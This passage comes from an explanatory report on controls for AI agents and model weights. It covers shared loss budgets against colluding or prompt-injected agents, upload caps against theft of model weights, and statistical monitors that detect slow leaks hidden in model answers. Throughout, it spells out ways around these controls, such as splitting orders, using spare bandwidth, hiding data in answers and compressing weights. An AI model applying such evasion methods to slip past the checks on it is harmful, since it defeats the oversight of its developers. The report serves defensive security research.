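In another simulation, attackers who controlled several agents moved $1.5 million in orders that each stayed within the individual limits, which raised the company's losses from 2.4 to 3.9 times its tolerance.

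Under the shared budget, the attackers moved only $459,000, however finely they split their orders. Ten orders of $5,000 use $26,000 of the budget, the same as one order of $50,000. The most anyone could move is $250,000 ÷ 0.52, or about $481,000, so the attackers used nearly the whole budget and left little for honest agents. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut the attackers' total to $200,000. Even with 40 colluding agents, the company's losses stayed within its tolerance.

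Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tested splitting on a smaller scale, with a system that charges each of an agent's actions against a reserve. A $500 refund needed 675 units of reserve, more than the 500 available, so the system blocked it. Ten coupons of $50 each fell below the threshold for small payments, so they cost nothing and all went through. Chen fixed this by charging for the running total of payments to the same customer:

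charge = 1.5 × (total paid − 50), or zero if the total is below 50

Ten coupons then need 675 units, the same as the single refund. But if the system checked the coupons one at a time, seven of them, worth $350, would go through before the reserve ran out. Chen's system therefore checks the whole set before paying any of them, and blocks all ten. To do this, it must identify in advance that the coupons belong together, which is harder when they come from different agents.

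### The cost in useful work

When the budget equaled the tolerance, all routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the orders in the burst did (about 17 of 125). Halving the budget still let 93% of routine orders through, so the budget mainly restricts the burst.

A larger budget admits more of the burst, but above about 1.5 times the tolerance, the risk of losses exceeding the tolerance grows. With a budget of twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. This follows from the charges, because average losses would be 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 times the tolerance, and normal variation pushes many runs above it.

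The blocked orders may have been good purchases, because buying quickly when prices rise can save money. The study reports how many orders went through but doesn't estimate the value of the blocked ones, so it can't show whether the company gained or lost money by blocking them.

Once the burst has used up the budget, later routine orders fail until the budget refills in the next window. An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose, as with a cap on cloud spending.

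Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested two ways to reduce this disruption. Limiting a misbehaving workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised the share of work another workflow completed from 48% to 89%. They also simulated an authority that could approve up to 50 more orders per window, which restored 93% of the orders after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure. Approved orders count against a separate allowance, so the ordinary budget stays the same and the records show who accepted the extra risk.

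But the study's measure of overshoot excludes losses that the authority approved, so by definition these approvals can't cause an overshoot. A company would need its own check on total losses, especially if its reviewers approve orders as readily as Citigroup's trader dismissed warnings.

A patient attacker can also wait for the budget to refill. In a simulated campaign spread over three windows, 72% got through because the budget reset each time. In tests, adding a limit over the longer period either stopped normal work or made no difference. Routine orders use about 85% of the budget in each window, or 255% of one window's budget over three windows. The tested limit of 150% would therefore block many honest orders. A limit loose enough for all of them would be close to the 300% that the three separate budgets already allow.

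### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits the charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are high enough. When the researchers halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, nearly the same rate as with a doubled budget, because halving the charges lets through twice as many orders. When they quadrupled the charges, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Staff would quickly notice that nearly all orders were failing, but they would not learn that charges were too low until the losses arrived. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward higher charges.

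Mislabelling has a similar effect. If attackers got the system to treat final transfers as refundable, they could move $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The program therefore has to identify the type of action itself, but it still relies on people to describe each tool correctly and keep those descriptions up to date.

A shared cause can also make many losses worse at once. In another test, the event that set off the buying also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%. A $15,000 order then lost $11,250 on average but still cost only $7,800 of budget. If half of the 32 orders that fit the budget come before the event and half after it, the average total is

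16 × $3,750 + 16 × $11,250 = $240,000

That leaves almost no margin, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while its records showed the budget intact.

Raising the charges once the event begins helps only if the system detects the event almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps, the detector was no better than having no detector. During the burst, the fifty agents together propose 2.5 orders per step, so ten steps produce 25 orders. At the old charge, these use about $195,000 of the budget, which may be all that was left.

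*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows that multiplying separate averages can badly understate expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee, of the Federal Reserve, simulated 500,000 sessions with customer service agents. An attack made harmful actions more likely, increased the damage they could reach and made recovery less likely, all at once. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The inputs are illustrative, so the ratio between the two loss figures would differ for a real company.

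### Losses beyond the 95th percentile

Charging each action its 95th-percentile loss ignores how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so it uses none of the budget. With two such independent actions, the chance that at least one loses $10 million is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of their total loss is $10 million, although their charges still add up to zero.

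Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids this problem. It would charge $8 million for each of these actions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge the weakness of percentiles and note that their design would work with another measure. The two kinds of measure differed almost tenfold in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where the 99th percentile of losses per session was about $17,000 and the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $166,000.

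Even a well-chosen charge may be unsuitable for some actions. In the same simulation, each session still had a 0.066% chance of a large, irreversible transfer after human review, or about 660 such transfers a year at a million sessions a year. Nagaraj and Lee argue that operators should make such actions technically impossible instead of rationing them.

### Evidence that agents react alike

A shared budget is most useful if agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public tests: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in material that agents read.

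One analysis of τ-bench treated repeated runs of the same task as a fleet and examined 165 tasks with at least three runs each. Agents on the same task took the same kinds of action far more often than expected by chance. This is weak evidence about price alerts, because agents that receive the same refund request ought to issue the same refund.

The AgentDojo runs are closer to the purchasing example because the agents had different tasks but encountered the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of agents took the same kind of external action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. The categories are broad, such as paying, sending or deleting, so two agents that both sent something may have sent different things. Neither test measures money lost, so it's unclear from the records whether recoveries would also fall together.

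Other studies also suggest that agents' decisions are correlated. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value, they found that the rest was still correlated between models, and more strongly between capable ones. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. In a simulated market, AI traders kept prices closer to their true value than random traders did. But when all the AI traders read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

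A company might hope to reduce correlation by using several models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI forecasters made the same mistakes. The correlation was 0.68 between agents using the same model and 0.40 between agents using different ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent agents:

equivalent number = agents ÷ (1 + (agents − 1) × correlation)

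Ten agents running on one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten running on different models to about 2.2. For fifty agents, the formula gives 1.5 with one model and 2.4 with different models. If purchasing errors behaved like forecasting errors, mixing models would help, but a fleet of fifty agents would still be equivalent to far fewer than fifty independent buyers.

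A model update can also be the shared trigger. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested shopping agents in a mock online shop and found that in some categories the agents concentrated their purchases on a few products. When Google replaced a preview of one model with the official release, the model's favoured products changed substantially, and its preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. Newer models may have other preferences, but an update can still change every agent's purchases on the same day.

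Nagaraj and Lee estimated how much such correlation raises the reserves that agents need. In their simulation, 256 independent agents needed $153 each, or about $39,000 in total, to cover recoverable losses at the 99th percentile. When all of them used the same model, they needed $782 each, or about $200,000 in total.

Insurers have seen few losses of this kind so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, concludes that the risk of one cause producing many claims currently seems low or manageable because most deployments are narrow. It predicts that this risk will grow quickly as more companies depend on the same few model providers.

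### Where the charges would come from

The researchers chose how losses vary in the simulation and calculated the charges from the same figures, so the charges were correct except where the researchers deliberately introduced errors. The 300 runs without an overshoot show that the accounting works, but not that a company could estimate its own charges accurately enough.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest starting with cautious estimates, testing them on past records and correcting them as final settlements show how much money came back. Correcting the estimates this way would be slow for rare losses. Among 20 past orders of one type, on average only one exceeds the 95th percentile, so the estimate depends on one or two bad outcomes, perhaps none of them from a crisis.

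The simulated agents propose orders at random, but real agents might respond to a refusal by trying again, choosing another supplier or looking for a tool with a lower charge. The simulation also leaves out refunds, which would return some budget and let more orders through, so it probably overstates the disruption to honest work.

Reserving and confirming a charge at all three levels took just 2.6 microseconds on one machine that kept its records only in memory. A real system would also have to save those records and keep them consistent across machines. If the machines lost contact, the company would have to either block orders or risk spending the same budget twice.

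Losses from purchases are also easier to measure than losses from many other actions, because they are mostly money. There is no agreed way to compare leaked data, an outage and a damaged reputation on one scale, so the researchers suggest that a company may need a separate budget for each kind of harm.

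## Upload limits on servers that hold AI model weights

A loss budget is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. A company that wants to stop thieves from copying an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can instead count the bytes that leave its servers, which are easier to measure. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

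Weights are unusually large for a secret. A leading model's weights take up roughly one to several terabytes (TB), while a 500-token answer takes up about a kilobyte, so a billion such answers would fit in 1 TB. If a company caps all outbound traffic at 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, an attacker needs at least ten days to send 1 TB (1,000 GB) of weights over the network, even with complete control of the servers. The same cap can't protect a password or a customer list, because either would fit into a few seconds of ordinary traffic.

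### A lifetime budget for a model's answers

Ryan Greenblatt worked out this idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In its strongest form, the cap is a lifetime limit on the total data uploaded. If all the answers a model ever writes take up less space than its weights, the company can set this limit below the size of the weights, so that nobody could copy the whole model over the network.

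Greenblatt thought this might be possible for a company's best model. A company that expected to generate far more text than it had used in training would usually do better to train a stronger model instead. By a common rule of thumb, developers trained a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights). If the model then writes as many tokens as it read in training, its answers take up 40 times as much space as its weights, at 2 bytes per token and 1 byte per parameter. The company would have to compress the answers to less than a fortieth of their size to stay within the lifetime budget.

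Greenblatt's example was a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. Compressed to 1 bit per token, the books take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. At 0.1 bits, they take up 10 TB. A small experiment published with the proposal got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. The assumed 100 TB of weights also looks high now, since more recent estimates for leading models range from 1 to 10 TB. With 10 TB of weights, the books would use up the whole upload budget even at 0.1 bits per token.

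Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even if they gave no strong guarantee.

### How long a rate cap delays a thief

A busy model soon sends out more text than a lifetime budget would allow, so the company needs a cap that refills, for example each day. A thief can then take the weights in pieces. The time this takes, in days, is

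T = size of the weights ÷ (daily egress allowed × share the thief can use)

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading model's weights take up about 1 TB and that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text each day. With a cap of 1 TB a day, a thief would need one day to copy the weights out using the whole allowance, or ten days using only a tenth of it.

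The estimate of daily text is very rough. It starts from the roughly 1 trillion tokens a day handled in November 2025 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The article converts this to 500 GB, counts half as answers and multiplies by four to allow for OpenAI's larger business. But 1 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each are 2 TB, so the same steps should give 4 TB a day, which reduces T to six hours. A commenter on the article estimated that only about a tenth of tokens are answers, which would lower the total to 0.8 TB.

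The commenter also made an estimate from Google's figures, which showed that it processed about 1 quadrillion tokens in a month in mid-2025. If a tenth of those tokens were answers, Google produced about 7 TB of answers a day, or 700 GB per data centre if it used ten. If growth continued at the same rate for the next eight months, these amounts would be 16 times larger. The commenter's final estimate was 1 to 10 TB of answers per data centre per day, with the same range for the size of the weights, and Rinberg largely agreed.

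| Weights | Egress allowed per day | T if the thief uses all of it | T if the thief uses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days |
| 10 TB | 10 TB | 1 day | 10 days |
| 10 TB | 1 TB | 10 days | 100 days |

The delay also shrinks as a service grows. Each time a company raises its cap to serve more customers without making its models larger, a thief can upload more of the weights in the same amount of time.

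As with a fleet of agents, it matters whether each server has its own cap or all of them share one. A provider may keep copies of the same weights in ten data centres, each with a cap of 1 TB a day. An attacker who controls all ten can copy a different tenth of the weights from each, so a 10 TB model takes one day to steal instead of ten. Rinberg describes an extreme case in which an attacker breaks into 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A separate cap on each server would hardly slow this attacker down.

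### Counting bytes where the thief can't interfere

An attacker who controls the servers can switch off any limit that runs on them, so the company has to count the uploaded bytes somewhere else. Rinberg estimates that the counter needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the cable can't carry more than the cap allows. A counter this simple is much easier to check than the software that runs the model.

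Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cables so that several independent devices can measure it. The company could build some of these devices from unusual hardware, in case an attacker has planted a flaw in standard hardware. If every device failed, a slow cable would still delay the attacker.

The cap also has to cover all outgoing data, including data sent over the connections that engineers use for maintenance. An attacker could send information through the timing of messages, which a meter that counts only their contents would miss. Greenblatt thinks a company could keep such leaks negligible, but this may require protecting the computers that operate the cable as well as the meters.

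### Compressing the answers

The cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so a company that wants a tighter cap has to send its answers in fewer bytes. Greenblatt proposes splitting the service between an inner data centre, which holds the protected model, and an outer one, which serves customers. The cap applies to data sent from the inner centre to the outer one. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could accept.

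1. The outer data centre gives a customer's question an identifier and passes both inside.
2. The protected model writes an answer.
3. The inner copy of the weaker model estimates how likely each token of that answer was, given the text before it. A technique called arithmetic coding uses these estimates to store likely tokens in very few bits.
4. The inner data centre sends out the compressed answer and the identifier.
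5. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to reverse the coding, and sends the customer the original answer, word for word.

If the weaker model gave a token probability p, encoding that token takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a 50% chance needs 1 bit, one with a 99% chance needs about 0.015 bits, and one with a 0.1% chance needs about 10. The server therefore has to send less data when the weaker model predicts the stronger one more accurately.

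Users' questions don't count toward the upload limit because they never have to leave the servers. This helps because models take in far more data than they produce. About 20 of Rinberg's colleagues in AI safety sent roughly 20 times as much data to models as they received. The company can also keep a model's intermediate reasoning on the servers, along with any draft answers the model doesn't choose. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on computers next to the inner data centre, under a separate upload limit.

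In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, a team that includes two Anthropic researchers, measured how far answers can be compressed. Using a small open model, Mistral-7B, they compressed real conversations between people and chatbots to 18% of their original size. They then trained small add-on weights, called LoRA adapters, for ten topics such as coding or creative writing. With the right adapter, the text shrank to 9% of its original size.

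A real system has to choose the adapter before it has the answer. The team's automatic selector, using only the question, picked the right topic just 55% of the time but still compressed the text to 10% of its original size. Mistakes made little difference because even the wrong adapters compressed it to 13% on average.

The researchers also tried asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On problems from a mathematics competition, the rewritten answers were about a quarter as long as the originals. Because the model had removed predictable phrases, the rewritten answers compressed less well, and the final size fell by only about half. The customer also receives the rewritten answer instead of the original. The researchers checked whether answers were correct, but not whether they were clear or useful for learning.

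The table shows how long the theft would take if the company lowered its cap in line with each method. The figures are for 1 TB of weights, 1 TB of uncompressed answers a day and a thief who uses the whole allowance.

| Method | Text tested | Compressed size | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | None | 100% | 1 day |
| Weaker model alone | Chatbot conversations | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Weaker model with an automatically chosen adapter | Chatbot conversations | 10% | 10 days |
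| Weaker model alone | Competition mathematics | 7.3% | 14 days |
| Short rewrite, then the weaker model | Competition mathematics | 3.9% | 26 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Mathematics, science and coding | 0.06% to 0.37% | 270 to 1,700 days |

Rinberg and colleagues give rounder figures of 5, 10, 20 and 250 days. The 20 days come from doubling the 10 days for ordinary compression, although the measured sizes imply somewhat more than 20. Results for mathematics may not apply to ordinary conversation, which makes up much of a chatbot's traffic.

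Attackers can also compress the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model's weights 16-fold with little loss of quality, which would shorten the upload time T by the same factor.

### Why ten yes-or-no answers are not enough

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether its approach to a calculation is correct. Anthropic's larger model Opus replies, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten replies have to leave the inner data centre, at one bit each. The inner data centre can run an identical copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so they don't have to be sent in.

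Haiku often still gets the answer wrong. Rinberg and colleagues looked at problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. After the ten questions, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of them on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from just 12 problems. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped only a little, and not consistently.

Even these results overstate how well the method works, because Opus had the correct solution when it replied, which it would not have when answering a real customer. Much of the improvement also came from Haiku reviewing its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku solved 23% of those it had previously failed when Opus answered its questions, and 19% when it answered them itself. On competition mathematics, it did slightly better without Opus.

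Some information doesn't fit a yes-or-no format. If Haiku can't calculate the square root of 17 to several decimal places, answers about its method won't supply the digits. The researchers did not test open-ended requests, such as advice or creative writing, which may have no single correct answer.

A company could use the ten questions where they work and ordinary compression elsewhere, but it would gain much less than the table suggests. If the questions work for half of all answers and the other half shrink to 10% of their size, the average compressed size is about 5% of the original, so T is about 20 days. The company would also need a reliable way to recognise when the questions fail, which the automatic judges in the study did not provide.

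Both the questions and arithmetic coding depend on two copies of the weaker model producing identical results. Different chips can produce slightly different numbers, and with arithmetic coding one mismatch can garble the rest of the answer.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold weights, and calls them more experimental than the company's other security measures. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected. To set the limits, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

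In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the controls make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It did not claim that they make theft impossible, and it did not claim to protect weights against governments that target the company specifically or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process them. According to the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), it widened the exclusion for insiders in the same month that it announced the controls. An insider with such access may be able to raise the upload cap, exempt a connection from it or carry the weights out of the building.

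Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report still lists egress limits among ten controls. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. It also acknowledged that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet withstand the most capable state attackers. The company expects thieves to become more interested in weights as companies close off other ways of getting at their models.

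In its public descriptions of the control, Anthropic doesn't state the limit or say whether it applies to a server, a data centre or the whole company, so outsiders can't calculate T. Keeping the limit secret has some value, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it.

Anthropic sees egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, describes a small trial of isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but it had not focused on the physical security such environments would need. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". These environments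 would still have to send answers out, so capping their remaining connections would be useful.

### Room for busy hours

The calculations so far assume that customers use the model evenly throughout the day. In practice, a company has to set the upload limit high enough for busy periods, and a thief can use the spare capacity at quieter times.

Suppose customers need 1 TB a day on average, but for four hours they use three times that rate. A simple rate cap has to allow the peak rate of 3 TB a day, so a thief can copy 1 TB of weights in eight hours. Rinberg suggests a token bucket instead. A bucket that holds 0.3 TB and refills at 1.2 TB a day can cover the same peak. Customers use 0.5 TB during the four busy hours, of which 0.2 TB comes from the refill and 0.3 TB from the bucket. A thief who starts with a full bucket then needs 14 hours, because 0.3 TB is available at once and the remaining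 0.7 TB arrives at 0.05 TB an hour.

A thief who took the whole allowance would leave nothing for customers, and a commenter on Rinberg's article pointed out that someone would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. To avoid this, the thief can use only what customers leave over. With the token bucket above, that is 0.2 TB a day on average, so T is five days. Halving the headroom would double T, but a sudden rush of customers would be more likely to hit the cap. Those false blocks would leave innocent customers' questions unanswered.

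The thief could also try to hide stolen data in the model's answers to customers. Greenblatt expects this to be slow because people would notice if many answers became strange or worse. But the company then has to look for leaks within traffic that the cap allows.

The headroom grows if the model also produces pictures, speech or video. These take up far more space than text, so a company that sends them through the same connection needs a much higher cap. It could use a separate connection for them, but only if the machines behind it hold no copy of the protected weights.

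### Small weights and other ways around the cap

Some valuable weights are too small for a cap to protect. A company might run a freely available model on its own computers and add a LoRA adapter trained on its own data. Only the adapter is secret, and it may be just 100 MB. If the company's staff need 1 GB of outgoing data a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a thief could take the adapter in 2.4 hours. Compressing the model's answers to 10% of their size would allow a lower cap, but the theft would still take only a day.

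An attacker may not need to take the weights. Someone who controls the servers can run the model there, without the usual monitoring, and send out only the results. A plan for a cyberattack takes up a few kilobytes, so no practical cap on bytes would stop it. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than theft, but still potentially very harmful. The company can end this misuse by regaining control of its servers, but it can't take back weights that someone has copied elsewhere. A customer can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, which pass through the cap like any others.

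Physical theft bypasses the network, and a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. Greenblatt therefore proposes a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search people on the way out and staff work in groups and watch one another. This would be expensive for a building that many people enter each day, but servers need maintenance only occasionally.

### Using the extra time

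A longer T helps only if someone detects the theft and stops it before it finishes. Brown and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the company has the same chance p of detecting the thief each day. The thief then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T

If p, the chance of catching the thief on any given day, is 10%, a thief who needs one day succeeds 90% of the time, one who needs ten days 35%, and one who needs 26 days about 6%. If nobody reads the alarms, p is zero and the thief always succeeds, however tight the cap. Knight Capital's staff received 97 warning emails before the market opened, but they made no difference.

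The chance of detection also depends on how much of the traffic the thief takes. A larger share shortens T but makes each day riskier. A thief who can finish within an hour may not care about being noticed, because the company probably can't react in time. The cap removes that option. Rinberg describes its purpose as slowing a theft that would be too fast for people to stop, so that it takes days or weeks. Monitoring then has to extend that to something like two years, when newer models may have made the stolen one much less valuable.

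The company needs to act quickly once it has evidence. If T is 14 hours and staff take six hours to confirm an alarm and get permission to disconnect the servers, the alarm has to sound within the first eight hours. Automatically blocking unusual traffic is faster than waiting for staff. It will sometimes interrupt honest customers, but an hour-long false block does far less harm than the theft of a model.

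A company can also make it harder for a thief to combine pieces of the weights stolen on different days. Greenblatt points out that the company can reorder the neurons inside a model without changing its answers. If it does this regularly, pieces copied before and after a reordering no longer fit together. The thief then has to either work out how they match, which may be hard to do unnoticed, or use much more of the upload allowance.

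## Detecting a slow leak of model weights below the upload limit

An upload limit doesn't distinguish stolen data from customers' answers. A thief who controls the servers can therefore stay within the limit by hiding a little of the weights in ordinary-looking answers each day, and finish after many months. To catch this, the company has to check whether the answers are the ones its model should have given.

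*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect a slow leak of model weights. The method is called inference verification because inference means running a trained model to get answers.

### Repeating requests on a trusted server

A language model chooses each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, text and seed should choose the same token. The check uses this:

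1. The company logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model, in a record that nobody can alter later.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged answers at random and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
3. It compares these tokens with the ones the customer received. If they differ more than expected, the security team investigates.

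The trusted server can check an answer by reading it and the question in one pass, which typically processes tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as writing the answer again. It only needs to check a random sample. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The thief must not be able to predict which answers will be sampled, or they could hide the stolen data in the others.

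### Why honest answers also differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in a model's answers to server load, because a server that handles more requests at once may add the numbers in a different order. In one test, a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

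With software that fixes the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same, but in a speed test the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. If every server worked this way, a single mismatch would show that something was wrong, but not every server does yet. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of two widely used programs for running models. Most configurations reproduced one model's calculations exactly, but none did so for another model. Their own program passed all 5,488 comparisons, although it is slower than the ordinary modes. Exact repetition also requires the trusted server to use the same setup as the servers it checks, which makes it harder to keep it independent of them.

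For now, a check has to allow for some mismatches that occur without any tampering. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when a second server repeated the work, and that the noise depended on the hardware and software. One token was rarely enough evidence to decide anything, and some subtle changes to a model took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect reliably.

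### Why an alarm on a single event fails both ways

Rinberg and colleagues sort tokens into three classes. A token is safe if ordinary noise could plausibly explain it. Otherwise it is suspicious if the model ranked it among its top choices, and dangerous if the model ranked it lower. For one 30-billion-parameter model, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text's capacity, so a one-day theft would take more than 200 days. They let each company decide how to combine the results from many tokens.

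The simplest policy is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. Suppose that one honest answer in 1,000 contains such a token. The chance of at least one false alarm in n answers is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% after 1,000 answers and over 99.99% after 10,000. A stricter definition of "dangerous" delays the false alarm, but as long as honest answers can ever meet it, one will eventually come.

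The same policy can miss a steady leak. Suppose a weaker kind of event occurs in 5% of honest answers and 8% of a leaking server's answers. Each event looks like an honest one, so only the total reveals the leak. In 10,000 answers, the leaking server would produce about 800 events instead of 500, far more than chance could explain.

A company that counts events also has to decide when to test the count. If each weekly test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 41%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mistake in science, where researchers keep collecting data until a result looks significant. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The expected-cost rule for card payments doesn't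 solve this, because it is applied to each account only once.

### Multiplying the evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published a method in October 2026 that lets a company look after every answer. The evidence against a server starts at 1. After each checked answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious event and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ sets how strongly each answer changes the evidence.

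With q = 0.05 and λ = 10, an event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5, and an answer without an event multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Two answers without an event reduce the evidence from 1 to 0.25. Three events in a row then raise it to about 289.

If an honest server produces events in exactly 5% of its answers, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. Ramdas and colleagues compare this to gambling. The monitor starts with $1 and bets that the server is misbehaving, at odds that would be fair if the server were honest. No strategy makes money on average at fair odds, so a large fortune is evidence that the server isn't honest.

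A gambler who bets too much can lose even with an advantage. With λ = 10, one event makes up for only about three uneventful answers, so in the long run the evidence shrinks unless more than 23% of answers contain an event. If a leak causes events in a share r of answers, the evidence grows fastest with

λ = (r − q) ÷ (q × (1 − q))

Nobody knows r in advance, so the monitor estimates it from the answers it has already checked. It sets λ to zero if the estimate is no higher than q, and it caps λ at 0.5 ÷ q, which is 10 when q is 0.05.

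The table shows roughly how many answers it takes for the evidence to reach 200, the study's alarm level, if q is 5% and λ has its best value from the start.

| Answers with an event during the leak | Best λ | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2 | 5,300 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 660 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 260 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 38 |
| 40% | 7.4 | 10 |

A thief who causes a fifth as many extra events (one percentage point above q instead of five) can continue for about 20 times as many answers before being detected. The real monitor usually takes longer than this, because it first has to learn a good λ.

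### Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1%

An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance, or 0.5%, of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with $1 and stopped at $200 would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible at fair odds.

The argument holds only if q is at least as high as the true honest rate. The researchers estimated q from a limited number of honest answers, which might by chance contain unusually few events, so they set q high enough that the chance of an underestimate is also at most 0.5%. Adding the two 0.5% limits gives at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

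This caution makes the monitor less sensitive. The researchers tracked seven kinds of event and estimated their rates from 125 answers per model. Under their formula, an event that never occurred in those answers still gets a q of about 5.6%, so the monitor would not accumulate evidence of a leak that caused the event in 4% of answers. With 1,450 answers and still no event, q would fall to about 0.5%, and evidence of the same leak would build up quickly.

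The alarm level may also be higher than necessary. The evidence often jumps well past 200, so the true chance of a false alarm is lower than the limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the difference and use it to lower the alarm level while keeping false alarms within the limit. A lower level would catch leaks sooner, but the calculation requires knowing how the evidence behaves on honest traffic.

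The guarantee also depends on practical conditions. The company must collect the honest answers when it knows that nobody has tampered with the server, or an existing leak would count as normal. The mix of questions, the model, the hardware and the software must then stay the same. If a new product brings in questions with longer answers, honest mismatches may become more common and set off the alarm. The company should therefore estimate q again after such a change, but each fresh start brings a new 1% risk. The trusted server, the logs and the choice of seeds must all be out of the thief's reach.

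### The October 2026 experiment

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using questions from real chatbot conversations. For each model, they calibrated on 250 honest answers, using half to define the seven kinds of event and the other half to estimate how often each occurs.

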